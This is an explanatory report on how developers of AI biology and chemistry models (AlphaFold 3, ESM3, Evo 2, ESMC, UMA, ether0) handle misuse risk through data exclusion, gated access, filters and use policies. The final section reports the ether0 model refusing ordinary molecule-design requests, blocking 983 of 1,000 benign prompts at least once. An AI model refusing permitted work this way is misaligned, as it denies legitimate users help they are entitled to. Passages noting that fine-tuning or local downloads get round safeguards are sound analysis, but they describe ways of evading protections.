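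The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, by Webster, Moulange and colleagues, gave 57 tools a combined score based on their misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. According to Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), the team collected 1,131 tools, with 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then picked the 57 to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant abilities.

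RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

Two percentages from the Index are easy to misread without their denominators. The 23 per cent of tools with high misuse potential are the 13 Red tools among 57 that the team chose because they were advanced, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of all 1,131 tools that is dangerous. The 61.5 per cent that are fully open source are eight of the 13 Red tools, so reclassifying just one would change the figure by almost eight percentage points.

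The 61.5 per cent is also partly a product of the scoring. Availability counts towards the combined score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. Chan and colleagues report a more informative result: the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility. If developers commonly restricted their more dangerous tools, those tools should have been less accessible, and a sample of 57 should have been enough to show it, though a weak tendency could have gone unnoticed.

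The Index therefore only partly supports the charitable reading of Epoch's figures. About half of even the advanced tools needed no immediate action, so it is unreasonable to expect a safeguard on every biology model. But some models in Epoch's survey deal directly with pathogens, including 38 trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A risk assessment is a reasonable precaution for these models, although their training data doesn't make them dangerous, since researchers also use such models to anticipate new variants and design vaccines. Only about 12 models outside the frontier group have a risk assessment, so even if all 12 were GISAID models, roughly 26 of the 38 would have none.

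Public data are not enough to calculate the share of Red tools that have safeguards, which would be the most useful figure. The Index does not name its 57 tools, and Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this omission as a deliberate precaution. Epoch removes safeguard information from its public database and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest. Both decisions are sensible, since the two lists together would show which dangerous tools are unprotected. RAND is developing a successor to the Index that will assess new tools as they appear. RAND plans to reserve the detailed results for trusted government users and to offer developers a calculator for estimating their own model's risk.

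### What fine-tuned models inherit

Most developers in Epoch's survey share at least part of their work. About 58 per cent of the models come with code to run them, 46 per cent with training data, 28 per cent with training code and 23 per cent with open weights. Epoch credited a model with open code or weights only if the paper said so, so the true shares may be higher.

The low figure for open weights does not mean that three-quarters of developers are being careful. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so anyone with the training code and data could often train a copy at modest cost. Only 3.8 per cent of the models, about 45, are available solely through a hosted API, and commercial frontier language models probably account for many of those.

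Developers also build new models from open ones. Epoch found that 253 of the 1,196 biology models in its survey, about a fifth, were fine-tuned from an existing model, meaning that developers trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This practice is standard with language models. The most popular base was ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, with 58 derivatives. ProtBERT had 15, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 had seven each.

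If a popular base model had a safeguard that survived fine-tuning, dozens of models built on it would get the safeguard without effort from their developers. Whether a safeguard survives depends on where it is implemented.

Data exclusion affects the weights themselves, so a derivative model starts with the same gaps as its base. A version of Evo 2 fine-tuned on plant genomes, for example, will probably still contain little information about human viruses. But fine-tuning can fill the gap, and it partly did for Evo 2. Chan and colleagues report that researchers fine-tuned the model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. A public-health team could undo the exclusion in the same way, without bad intentions, because it needs a model for influenza.

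Derived models also start with any safeguards that post-training built into the original model's weights, but further training can weaken them. Developers have tried locking the weights so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore a hazardous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many safeguards for biological and chemical tools have not been thoroughly tested and that users can remove them from open-weight models.

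Output filters are separate from the weights, so derivative models do not inherit them. An access gate covers only the original download, so an approved user can post a derivative without a gate unless the licence forbids it and somebody enforces the licence.

The results of a misuse evaluation do not reliably apply to fine-tuned versions of the model, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model better at some task. A reassuring result for a general protein model is weak evidence that a version later trained to predict how viruses escape antibodies is safe.

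Epoch's survey cannot show how often any of this happens. Epoch used Gemini to look for safeguards in each model's own paper, so a derivative that kept its base model's data exclusion would count as unprotected if its paper didn't mention it. A derivative whose paper repeated the base model's safety claims might count as protected, even if fine-tuning had undone the safeguards. The survey also leaves out the most popular base models, such as ESM-2 from 2022, because they were released before September 2024. Better practices among new models would not change ESM-2, which teams can still download, or its 58 existing derivatives.

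## What have the leading biology developers adopted?

Epoch AI found that few biology models have documented safeguards, but the developers of AlphaFold 3, ESM3, Evo 2 and ESMC have all published something about misuse. Their releases, from May 2024 to May 2026, probably reflect close to the field's best safety practice. The checklist covers what each developer tested and found, and the public record also gives some idea of whether the findings changed who could use the model.

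### AlphaFold 3 and the expert assessment

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, alone or together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, a drug developer, launched it in May 2024. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published the same day by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, explained why Google DeepMind considered the model safe to release.

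Google DeepMind's responsible-development team wrote an assessment with the AlphaFold developers and outside experts, estimating how likely and how large the possible harms and benefits were. An internal safety council then reviewed it. Over the whole development of AlphaFold, not only its third version, the company also consulted more than 50 specialists in fields from virology and DNA synthesis to national security.

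The decision was based on comparing AlphaFold 3 with what people could already use. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, including proteins from viruses and other pathogens, and other AI tools could predict more. Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 brought no "material uplift in risk" compared with other leading structure predictors.

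Judging a release this way is reasonable, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally good one is freely available. But the standard rises with each release, so a series of models that each improve slightly on the last could all pass, even if the final one is far more capable than the first. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, also considered comparable open tools before it released its structure predictor, ESMFold2, in 2026. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3.

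Griffin and colleagues also relied on a distinction between predicting and designing. Most worries about specialised biology models concerned tools that design new proteins, and they wrote that AlphaFold is not such a tool. That distinction has become less secure, because a structure predictor can become part of a design system. Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2 to design new proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36 to 88 per cent of the compact designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. A safety argument based on a model's intended use may therefore need revising once other researchers find more uses for the model.

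AlphaFold 3 has a detailed risk assessment but no published misuse evaluation. The published account does not describe any tasks that testers gave the model or report any scores, so outsiders cannot repeat a test, although they can dispute the assessment's reasoning.

Google DeepMind first offered the model through AlphaFold Server, a free website with most of the model's capabilities. The server rejected a small number of viral protein sequences. Since the company had already judged the model safe, it presented this filter as an experiment to prepare for later, more powerful models. It wanted to learn how well screening worked and how to avoid blocking legitimate research, and it invited comments from biosecurity specialists. Practising a safeguard on a low-risk model is close to the original purpose of staged release.

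In November 2024, six months after the launch, Google DeepMind published the code and began giving the trained weights to academics who applied for them. Safety findings do not seem to have determined this timing, although the sequence resembles a staged release. The model had already passed its assessment in May, and Griffin and colleagues did not tie any later step to what the company might learn from the server. A researcher who runs the model on a university computer bypasses the server's filter.

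### ESM3 in small and large versions

EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, launched the protein model ESM3 in June 2024. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, structure and function at once. A user can specify part of any of these and the model fills in the rest, which makes it the kind of design tool that Griffin and colleagues distinguished from AlphaFold. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, 70 times as many as the smallest.

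EvolutionaryScale's models have since moved to Biohub, which now hosts the original launch post, *ESM3*. In that post, EvolutionaryScale announced a framework for responsible development, with promises to communicate risks, evaluate models rigorously before public deployment, adopt precautions and keep governments and civil society informed. The framework was inspired by the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up principles for genetic engineering, and by newer proposals from researchers in biological design. The post contains no results from a risk evaluation.

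The company let people download the smallest version, ESM3-open, and offered the larger ones through hosted services. According to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses from the open model's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the component that describes a protein's function. The launch post mentions no comparable removal for the larger versions.

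This division makes sense because EvolutionaryScale restricted data more strictly where it was about to lose control over access.

The card gives the training set as 2.78 billion natural proteins and 771 billion tokens, the same figures that EvolutionaryScale advertised for the whole ESM3 family, so the totals do not show how much the company removed. The phrase "some proteins" also does not specify which ones stayed in.

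The card also has no test results, and the outside evidence is mixed. Bloomfield and colleagues point to weaker performance on viruses, while Chan and colleagues point to gaps that red-teamers found. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says that excluding data from the Evo and ESM families left useful abilities intact. Pannu advocates data controls, so this is a favourable summary.

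EvolutionaryScale widened access to the hosted versions in stages. Nagel (2024) reported a closed beta, a trial for selected users, in June 2024. The company said it would give priority to applicants whose work could advance science and produce tools that benefit the world. By January 2025, the service was in public beta and offered academic and industry scientists a free preview for a limited time, according to an update at the top of EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. These are ordinary steps in launching a software product. The company did not report what it learned about misuse from the closed beta, or whether a bad finding would have delayed the public beta.

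The small model once had a sign-up form as well. An earlier version of EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* asked applicants whether their work was computational or experimental and how they had heard about ESM3, and required them to agree to non-commercial use. The question about how they had heard of the model would be more useful for marketing than for biosecurity review. Biohub, the model's new owner, now distributes it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and forbids no particular application. The new licence removed the non-commercial condition but did not affect the data exclusion, which the developers had built into the model.

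### Evo 2 and the search for missing abilities

The safety work on Evo 2 began with the reaction to its predecessor. The developers of the first Evo had warned that a model able to identify which DNA sequences are biologically fit could help find new drug targets but also help create harmful microorganisms. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), three of whose authors had worked on Evo, took up that warning and argued for governing such models. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues say they collaborated with the experts who had raised concerns about the first model. These experts knew what to look for, but the collaboration also gave those who tested the model an interest in its publication.

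The team kept the first Evo's exclusion of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) and ran three kinds of test on the resulting model.

The simplest measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a sequence. For a sequence of $N$ letters it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. A model that always predicted correctly with full confidence would score 1, and one that gave each of the four DNA letters an equal chance would score 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses, so it had not learned their patterns well from the rest of its training data.

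Another test compared Evo 2's likelihoods with results from deep mutational scanning, in which biologists make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The likelihoods did not correlate with the measurements for human viral proteins. A general weakness at this kind of prediction is an unlikely explanation, because Evo 2 did about as well as leading protein language models on bacterial and human proteins.

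Together with the red-teaming, these tests cover three abilities that a model might lose to different degrees: recognising a viral sequence, judging a change to it and writing a new one. All of the tests concern viruses, so they support no conclusion about other biological hazards.

People who have a model's open weights can partly undo a data exclusion, and testing before release cannot prevent this. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge the risk.

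Besides biosecurity, the team checked whether Evo 2's predictions about human genetic variants were less reliable for people of some ancestries, and found that it performed comparably well across populations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to contain this sort of breakdown. Evo 2's developers reported theirs in the research paper, alongside the biosecurity tests.

Brixi and colleagues decided before training to exclude the viruses, and tests confirmed that the exclusion had worked. They defended their unrestricted release by arguing that full openness lets other researchers examine, reproduce and extend the work, but admitted that it also lets many kinds of people use the model in unexpected ways. Publishing the training data has one clear safety benefit, because outsiders can check that the viruses are absent. They can't check this for ESM3-open from its model card alone.

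Full release is also permanent. If the developers found a fault in the exclusion, they could no longer recall the model, because others have already downloaded it. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update the team posted when *Nature* published the paper in March 2026, reports more than 88,000 downloads from GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face. It also describes the model's results since the preprint appeared in February 2025. Of 285 designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, 16 multiplied and stopped the growth of the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

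That success is consistent with the safety tests, because the developers had deliberately kept bacteriophages in the training data. It also shows how much a model's demonstrated abilities can grow after release. At the time of the preprint, the evidence that Evo 2 could write a working genome came only from computer analysis. A year later, there was laboratory evidence that it could write small ones. The Arc Institute expects later, more capable models to need further safety work.

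### Biohub's safety section

On 27 May 2026 Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model whose largest version has six billion parameters, and ESMFold2, which uses ESMC to predict protein structures. The release also included ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins, and a system for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target.

Biohub's model card for *ESMC* has a section called "Frontier Safety", a phrase familiar from language-model companies, such as in Google DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Biohub says in this section that it has set up a safety team to assess models before release. It tested for "capability uplift", another term from language-model evaluation, meaning how much more someone can do with a model than without it. The tests covered "specific misuse-relevant functional tasks".

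The card does not list the tasks, give scores or state what level of uplift Biohub would have considered too high. It refers readers to an appendix of the research paper for the details. The Evo 2 paper, by contrast, reports the main outcomes in its body, in language that a non-specialist can follow.

Biohub assessed each part of the release separately, including the atlas and the design system. This was sensible because a tool that turns predictions into new proteins may carry risks that the predictor alone does not. It then released all of them openly, "informed by our risk assessments", with the models under the MIT licence. The assessments may have shown that open release was safe, but because Biohub released every component openly, the decision does not show what it would have held back.

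ESMC seems to lack a safeguard used for the earlier ESM3-open, the removal of viruses or toxins from the training data. ESMC's card names the three collections of protein sequences used for training and explains how the developers grouped similar sequences, but neither the card nor the code page mentions removing any. ESMC mainly produces numerical descriptions of proteins for use in other programs, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. That difference could justify different treatment, but Biohub does not make that argument on either page.

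Biohub put its main restriction on its website, the Biohub Platform, where people can use the models for free. The platform detects and restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Biohub recognises that many scientists have good reasons to study these. Blocked researchers can fill in its *Request for Research Access* and may have to wait up to 30 days for approval.

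This is the strong form of gated access on the checklist, because a person or team decides on each application. But the same researcher could download ESMC or ESMFold2 and run it without the filter, so for capable users the restriction is more an inconvenience than a safeguard. It can still stop casual misuse by people who lack suitable hardware or the skill to install the software, and Biohub may learn from reviewing applications how to tell legitimate requests from worrying ones.

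It is unclear whether ESMC's six-billion-parameter version went through a staged release. Phylo (2026), a company that offers the model in its research software, called it "fully open for the first time" in May, but EvolutionaryScale's earlier *Cambrian Open License Agreement* already contains terms for an "Open Model" of that size. Even if the weights did stay on a server until 2026, the model changed owners in the meantime, and a new owner's preference for open science could explain the release of the weights as well as any safety finding could.

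In the press release that served as its main announcement, Biohub emphasises that scientists everywhere can use the models but never mentions the safety team, the tests or the filter. Readers have to open the model card or the code page to find them. On an older page about the model, *ESM Cambrian*, Biohub says the team continues to evaluate the effects of its releases after publication, which would be valuable if it reports what it finds.

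### One policy for chatbots and proteins

The card also forbids any use that Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits. The policy has some rules that could apply to almost any online AI service and others written for biology.

Most of the general rules would suit a chatbot. Users may not produce hate speech, impersonate people, write malware or offer medical, financial or legal advice without authorisation. They may not let the service make decisions about housing or employment without review by a qualified professional. These rules have little to do with predicting how a protein folds, though a few, such as the protection of health data, could matter to biologists. Meta's licence for UMA has the same odd mix of rules.

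The biological rules are more specific. Users agree not to "identify or reconstruct sequences of concern or restricted biological agents", work on biological or chemical weapons, or break biosafety standards. "Sequences of concern" is the biosecurity term for genetic or protein sequences that could contribute to serious harm. Unlike the clause on impersonation, these rules suggest that Biohub considered what users could do with a protein model in particular.

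Read literally, the ban on identifying such sequences would also apply to protective work. A company that screens DNA orders has to recognise sequences of concern to refuse them, and a public-health laboratory may need to identify a dangerous organism in a sample. Biohub's research-access form could allow such work on its platform, but the policy itself has no exception for it.

Another clause affects red-teaming by prohibiting users from probing or benchmarking the service or its safeguards for purposes that could enable misuse or harm. Biohub has reason to stop people from looking for gaps in its filter, but honest testers look for the same gaps, and publishing them could help an attacker. Cautious researchers might therefore conclude that the clause forbids their work. Software companies often solve this problem by promising not to take legal action against testers who report faults privately.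 Biohub invites users to report violations, but its policy includes no such promise.

Biohub reserves the right to monitor use and can suspend accounts on its platform, but it cannot observe a copy of ESMC on someone else's computer. Its legal position is also weaker for such copies, because the MIT licence allows unrestricted use of the software and does not mention Biohub's Acceptable Use Policy. On the code page, Biohub makes a request: "Please follow our Acceptable Use Policy when using the model."

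Biohub has a use policy, unlike most developers in the sample that Chae and colleagues studied. For people who download the models, though, the policy is mainly a statement of what Biohub considers acceptable.

### The four releases on the checklist

The table records what the developers documented. It includes risk information outside model cards, since two of the teams published theirs elsewhere.

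| Practice | AlphaFold 3 | ESM3 | Evo 2 | ESMC and ESMFold2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or other risk documentation | Separate biosecurity paper: full reasoning, no scores | Card for the open version: removed data, no results | Research paper: exclusions and results | Card with a safety section: refers to an appendix for results |
| Misuse evaluation | Risk assessment, no test described | Promised in the framework; launch post and card give no result | Tests described, with results | Tests announced; card omits tasks and scores |
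| Staged or gated release | Server first, then code, with weights for approved academics | Small version open; larger ones hosted, first for selected users | None: everything open | Weights open; website filter with reviewed exceptions |
| Red-teaming | None described | None described in the launch post or card | Described, with results | None described under that name |

Of the leading biology developers, the Arc Institute reported the most informative test results but did not restrict access, while Google DeepMind controlled access to AlphaFold 3 most closely and published no test. This makes some sense, since a developer that plans to give a model away has to convince others beforehand that it is safe, while one that runs the model on a server can correct mistakes later. A single score for "safety practices" would hide these differences.

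None of these public accounts describes a test result that delayed or narrowed a release. EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute removed data because they planned to publish weights, and Google DeepMind and Biohub found no reason against release. The models may have been safe enough. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted policies in 2023 that link test results to precautions in advance. The cards and announcements for the biology models set no comparable threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether an evaluation could have changed the decision.

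Some of these practices reached the teams through the biology community. In 2024, developers of biological models adopted Responsible AI x Biodesign, a statement of values and commitments that *AI and biosecurity* describes as "a crucial first step". According to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*, the scientists behind the ESM models were among more than 160 signatories. Brixi and colleagues cite the same commitments as the basis for assessing Evo 2 before publication. People also carried practices between projects. Jassi Pannu, for example, is an author of both the Evo 2 preprint and the ESMC paper.

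Less prominent teams have noticed these precautions. The developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, cite AlphaFold Server's blocked proteins and the exclusions in Evo and ESM3-open before they assess their own system. Their model needs viral data, so instead of excluding viruses they reported how many in the training data infect humans (0.2 per cent) or mammals (1 per cent), and they conclude that the risk is low. A small share of the data does not prove that the model learned little from it, and the passage describes no experiment to test this. But the developers gave figures that other researchers can question, which makes their assessment more useful than a general disclaimer.

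### When secrecy looks like caution

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery affiliate, set out a wider programme in *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026). It reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. The companies want to prevent misuse of their models and to use them against outbreaks, for example by making it cheaper to search sewage and other samples for the DNA of new pathogens.

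The part of the announcement about preventing misuse has four steps: modelling possible threats, evaluating models, adding safeguards and monitoring use. This is almost the same approach as the one used for language models. In describing it, the companies name Gemini, Google's language model, while they mention AlphaFold and AlphaGenome, a model of how the genome works, mainly as tools for defence. The announcement therefore shows that Google DeepMind has a developed process for biological risk, but not that its specialised biology models go through every step. It also includes no results from the filter on AlphaFold Server, which Griffin and colleagues had hoped would provide lessons for other developers.

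The companies are also adapting SynthID, Google's method for placing hidden marks in AI-generated material, to biological sequences. DNA suppliers could then recognise orders for marked sequences and examine them more closely. The mark would show where a sequence came from, but suppliers would still have to work out what it does. Checking for the mark would also miss sequences from models that don't add it.

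The companies favour trusted access for their most capable systems. Google DeepMind gives selected researchers its latest models for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic has set up a unit that will use the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine for governments and non-profit organisations during an outbreak.

Isomorphic presented that engine in February 2026 and has not released it. Outsiders cannot download its weights or fine-tune it, so they cannot remove whatever safeguards it has. Judged only by who has access, it is better protected than any of the four releases. But a company that makes its money from drug discovery would keep such a system to itself even if it were harmless, because competitors could use it to find the same drugs. The decision not to release it is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Isomorphic thought it too dangerous to share.

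Commercial secrecy may prevent misuse as effectively as deliberate caution while it lasts. But a developer that restricts a model for profit may sell access to anyone who pays enough if its interests change, whereas one that restricts it because of a test result has a reason to keep the restriction until the result changes. Secrecy also hides the information outsiders would need to know which motive a developer has. Isomorphic's July announcement includes neither a misuse evaluation nor an explanation of how it vets the organisations it works with, though the company could publish either without giving away the engine.

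## What happened in chemistry and materials models?

In March 2022, two years before the release of AlphaFold 3, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues warned chemists in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that somebody could misuse a drug-discovery model to design toxic compounds. King's College London, which employed one of the four, described in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), how their thought experiment about deliberate harm became a computational proof. The university hoped the paper would be a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for medicines.

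Within weeks, however, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the danger unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. The strength of this objection depends on what stops an attacker. If the hard part is making and handling a poison, a model that suggests new ones adds little. But export controls and suppliers' checks rely partly on lists of known chemicals, so a new compound might get past them.

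The warning led to much discussion. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper described it as a "teachable moment" that August on a Lawfare podcast produced by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022). Two years later, *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) still found no reliable safety evaluations for language models that operate chemistry tools. It called for automated red-teaming and suggested safety assessments when researchers publish. The US government then asked for advice on the safety of chemical and biological models, and EBRC, a biology research group, responded with *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The response's keywords include biosecurity but nothing about chemical weapons.

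By 2025, then, developers of chemistry models had good reason to know about the subject. Meta and FutureHouse took very different precautions when they released UMA and ether0 that year.

### Who can download UMA

Before downloading UMA, users must give Meta their legal name and other details on a form that they cannot correct afterwards. Meta warns that they may lose access to this model and others if they fill in the form badly. In the instructions, Meta does not ask what they plan to do with UMA. It can therefore learn who users are, if they tell the truth, but has little basis for judging whether to trust them, which makes this the weak form of gated access on the checklist.

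Meta gives no reason for excluding China, Russia, Belarus and comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions. The exclusions look more like trade policy than a judgement about dangerous chemistry, and the licence separately requires users to obey trade-control laws. The exclusions appear in a note on availability, although the licence grants "worldwide" rights.

Users may also redistribute UMA or models derived from it, but only under Meta's terms and with a copy of those terms included. The use policy therefore binds later recipients too, which the permissive licences on most open biology models don't do. However, the licence doesn't require later recipients to fill in the form and give Meta a name. Meta also says it processes no information about how people use the model, so it would have to learn of a breach from someone else. It can then end the licence and require the user to delete the files.

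A well-funded laboratory in an excluded country could probably train a model similar to UMA. Wood and colleagues promised to publish all of UMA's training code and data, and they planned to use roughly 10²² arithmetic operations for its main training run, about a two-hundredth of what Evo 2 needed. Meta distributes the largest collection of molecules, OMol25, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution, but it puts the same gate and chemistry licence on the small models it trained on that collection.

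Rival models also do much the same job. In Wood and colleagues' speed test on 1,000 atoms, the original small version of UMA completed 16 simulation steps a second, compared with 24 for a model from the MACE family and 30 for Orb-v3. A later version of UMA matched the MACE model's speed. UMA is more accurate than these rivals on some tasks, but restricting access to just one of several similar tools has a limited effect.

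### A chemistry policy without any chemistry

Meta's use policy for UMA, dated 14 May 2025, is almost word for word the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which Meta wrote for a language model.

The Llama 2 policy has four groups of rules. The first forbids breaking the law or violating other people's rights, with examples that include terrorism, human trafficking, sexual solicitation, harassment, discrimination in housing and employment, practising medicine or law without a licence, misusing personal data, and writing malware. The chemistry policy repeats all of these examples. It also repeats the second group, which forbids activities that risk death or injury and covers warfare, weapons, illegal drugs, critical infrastructure and self-harm. The third group forbids deception, including spam, defamation, impersonation and fake reviews. The fourth requires users to tell their own customers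 about known dangers.

Meta changed very little when it adapted the Llama 2 policy for chemistry. It replaced "Llama 2" with "Materials" or "FAIR Materials" (FAIR is its research laboratory), wrote a new opening paragraph and changed the email address for reports. Where the Llama 2 policy mentions dangers of "your AI system", the chemistry version has "your Materials". The word "chemistry", in any form, appears only in the title and the email address, and the policy doesn't mention toxic substances or explosives.

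Meta had a more suitable text available in its language-model policies. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* kept the Llama 2 rules, but the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, added two US laws by name, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act and the law that implements the international Chemical Weapons Convention. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also cites both. The policy for a chemistry model, published months after the Llama 3.2 policy, leaves out the chemical weapons law.

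The Llama 4 policy also prohibits some things that UMA's does not. Users may not remove safety measures, switch on functions that Meta has disabled, or connect the model to outside tools designed for unlawful or harmful conduct. The rules on safety measures and disabled functions would have little effect on UMA, which has no refusals or filters. The rule on outside tools could matter, since chemists normally run UMA inside other programs.

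Meta tailored the template for Chameleon, a research model that handles text and images, by adding rules against automated government decisions without human review, decisions about health or finance, and adult content. These are plausible concerns for that kind of model. Nobody seems to have asked what the plausible concerns are for a model that simulates molecules.

| Rule in the policy | Llama 2 | Chameleon | UMA | Llama 4 |
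|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spam, fake reviews or sexual solicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No passing off output as human-made | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No weapons development or illegal drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No activities covered by US arms regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names the biological and chemical weapons laws | No | No | No | Yes |
| No removing of safety measures | No | Yes | No | Yes |
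| No use with outside tools designed for harm | No | No | No | Yes |

### Does the missing law matter?

All four policies forbid activities covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military goods. ITAR applies to whatever is on the US Munitions List, so the list determines how much of the gap this prohibition fills.

Category XIV of the U.S. Munitions List, as set out in the U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), covers nerve agents, blister agents, incapacitating agents and some of the chemicals used to make them. It describes several of these as families of related molecules, so a close variant of a known agent may also be covered. The 2016 revision added a catch-all for unlisted chemical warfare agents "adapted for use in war", meaning selected or modified to do more damage. Newly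 invented compounds of the kind that worried Urbina and colleagues could fall under that heading.

The list leaves out about a dozen substances with civilian uses, including chlorine and phosgene, although armies used both as weapons in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but counts as a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. Naming the US law that implements the convention would have covered such cases.

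This omission has little legal effect, because UMA's policy also prohibits violence, terrorism, weapons development and "any other criminal activity", any of which would cover an attack with chlorine. But it suggests that Meta gave no particular thought to chemical weapons when it wrote the rules for its chemistry model.

The borrowed rules may cause more trouble for honest users. Category XIV also includes military gas masks, certain carbon filters and some equipment for detecting chemical agents. Wood and colleagues tested UMA on how strongly porous materials hold carbon dioxide, and a similar calculation could help design a better mask filter. Read literally, Meta's policy forbids that work if the filter is on the list. It also forbids uses related to "nuclear industries" and "regulated/controlled substances", with no exception for reactor safety or pain medicines. Yet Wood and colleagues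 list drug discovery as one of UMA's purposes. A chemist trying to follow the policy would have to ask Meta whether such work is allowed.

### What UMA's developers tested

Wood and colleagues devote one sentence to misuse. They acknowledge that "potential misuses exist" and say they reduced the risk by training on datasets designed for socially beneficial applications. They don't describe a possible misuse or test for one. The choice of data is also a weak precaution, because the same physics governs catalysts and poisons.

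They tested accuracy far more thoroughly. For each type of chemistry, they listed the approximate error below which a model becomes useful in practice, then reported UMA's results. The medium model's energy error is about 32 thousandths of an electronvolt for molecules sticking to the surface of a familiar type of catalyst, well below the target of 100. For gases in unfamiliar porous materials, it is 294, almost three times the target. They also explain that the small and medium versions fail when a molecule starts 7 ångströms from a surface. UMA's messages reach only 6 ångströms, so the model treats the molecule as if it were alone.

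Outsiders also test these models. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared UMA and similar models with laboratory measurements. The slowest model took about four times as long per simulation step as the fastest, but the gap in practical efficiency was more than 53-fold once the testers accounted for simulations that failed to finish. Meta warns on UMA's download page that the first small version has a bug in how energy grows with system size, and directs users to later versions.

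The researchers who build chemistry and materials models know how to set a threshold, run a test and publish a disappointing result. A misuse evaluation of UMA would involve the same steps, but someone would first have to decide which harmful ability to measure.

### ether0, a chemistry model that can refuse

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, released ether0 in June 2025. It is a 24-billion-parameter language model built from one by the French company Mistral. Users ask questions in ordinary English. The model reasons in English and answers with a molecule or a reaction written in SMILES, a notation that represents chemical structures as text. If safety practices carry over more easily to models that use words, ether0 should have some that UMA lacks.

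Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe how they made it. They collected 640,730 problems with checkable answers, such as naming the product of a reaction or changing a molecule so that it dissolves better. They first trained seven specialist models on groups of related problems, then combined the specialists' correct answers to train a single model, and finally trained that model on everything. For most of this work, the reward for an answer was

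$$r=\text{format}\times\text{accuracy}$$

where each term is normally 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. OpenAI's safe-completion training also multiplies two scores, but one of them is safety. Here a correct answer earned full marks whatever the molecule could do.

ether0's training tasks include 5,687 multiple-choice questions labeled "safety", which cover the hazards of chemical compounds. Learning that a solvent is flammable is useful, but it doesn't teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A keyword search like the one Chae and colleagues ran on model cards could easily count these questions as a safeguard.

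FutureHouse's actual safeguard was to train the finished model to refuse some requests. According to its model card for *ether0*, these include requests involving compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two more tightly controlled of the treaty's three lists, and questions on familiar malicious topics such as making explosives or poisons. Such training is standard practice for language models, and only the use of the treaty's schedules is specific to chemistry. UMA could not have copied this safeguard because it has no way to decline requests.

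The refusals often block honest users. *MolRGen* (2026), a set of tests for models that design molecules, gave ether0 1,000 ordinary prompts, many of them standard requests to improve a property of a molecule. The model refused at least once on 983 of them, citing harmful or prohibited substances. It refused about 11 per cent of all attempts to generate a molecule and about 40 per cent of attempts to predict a property.

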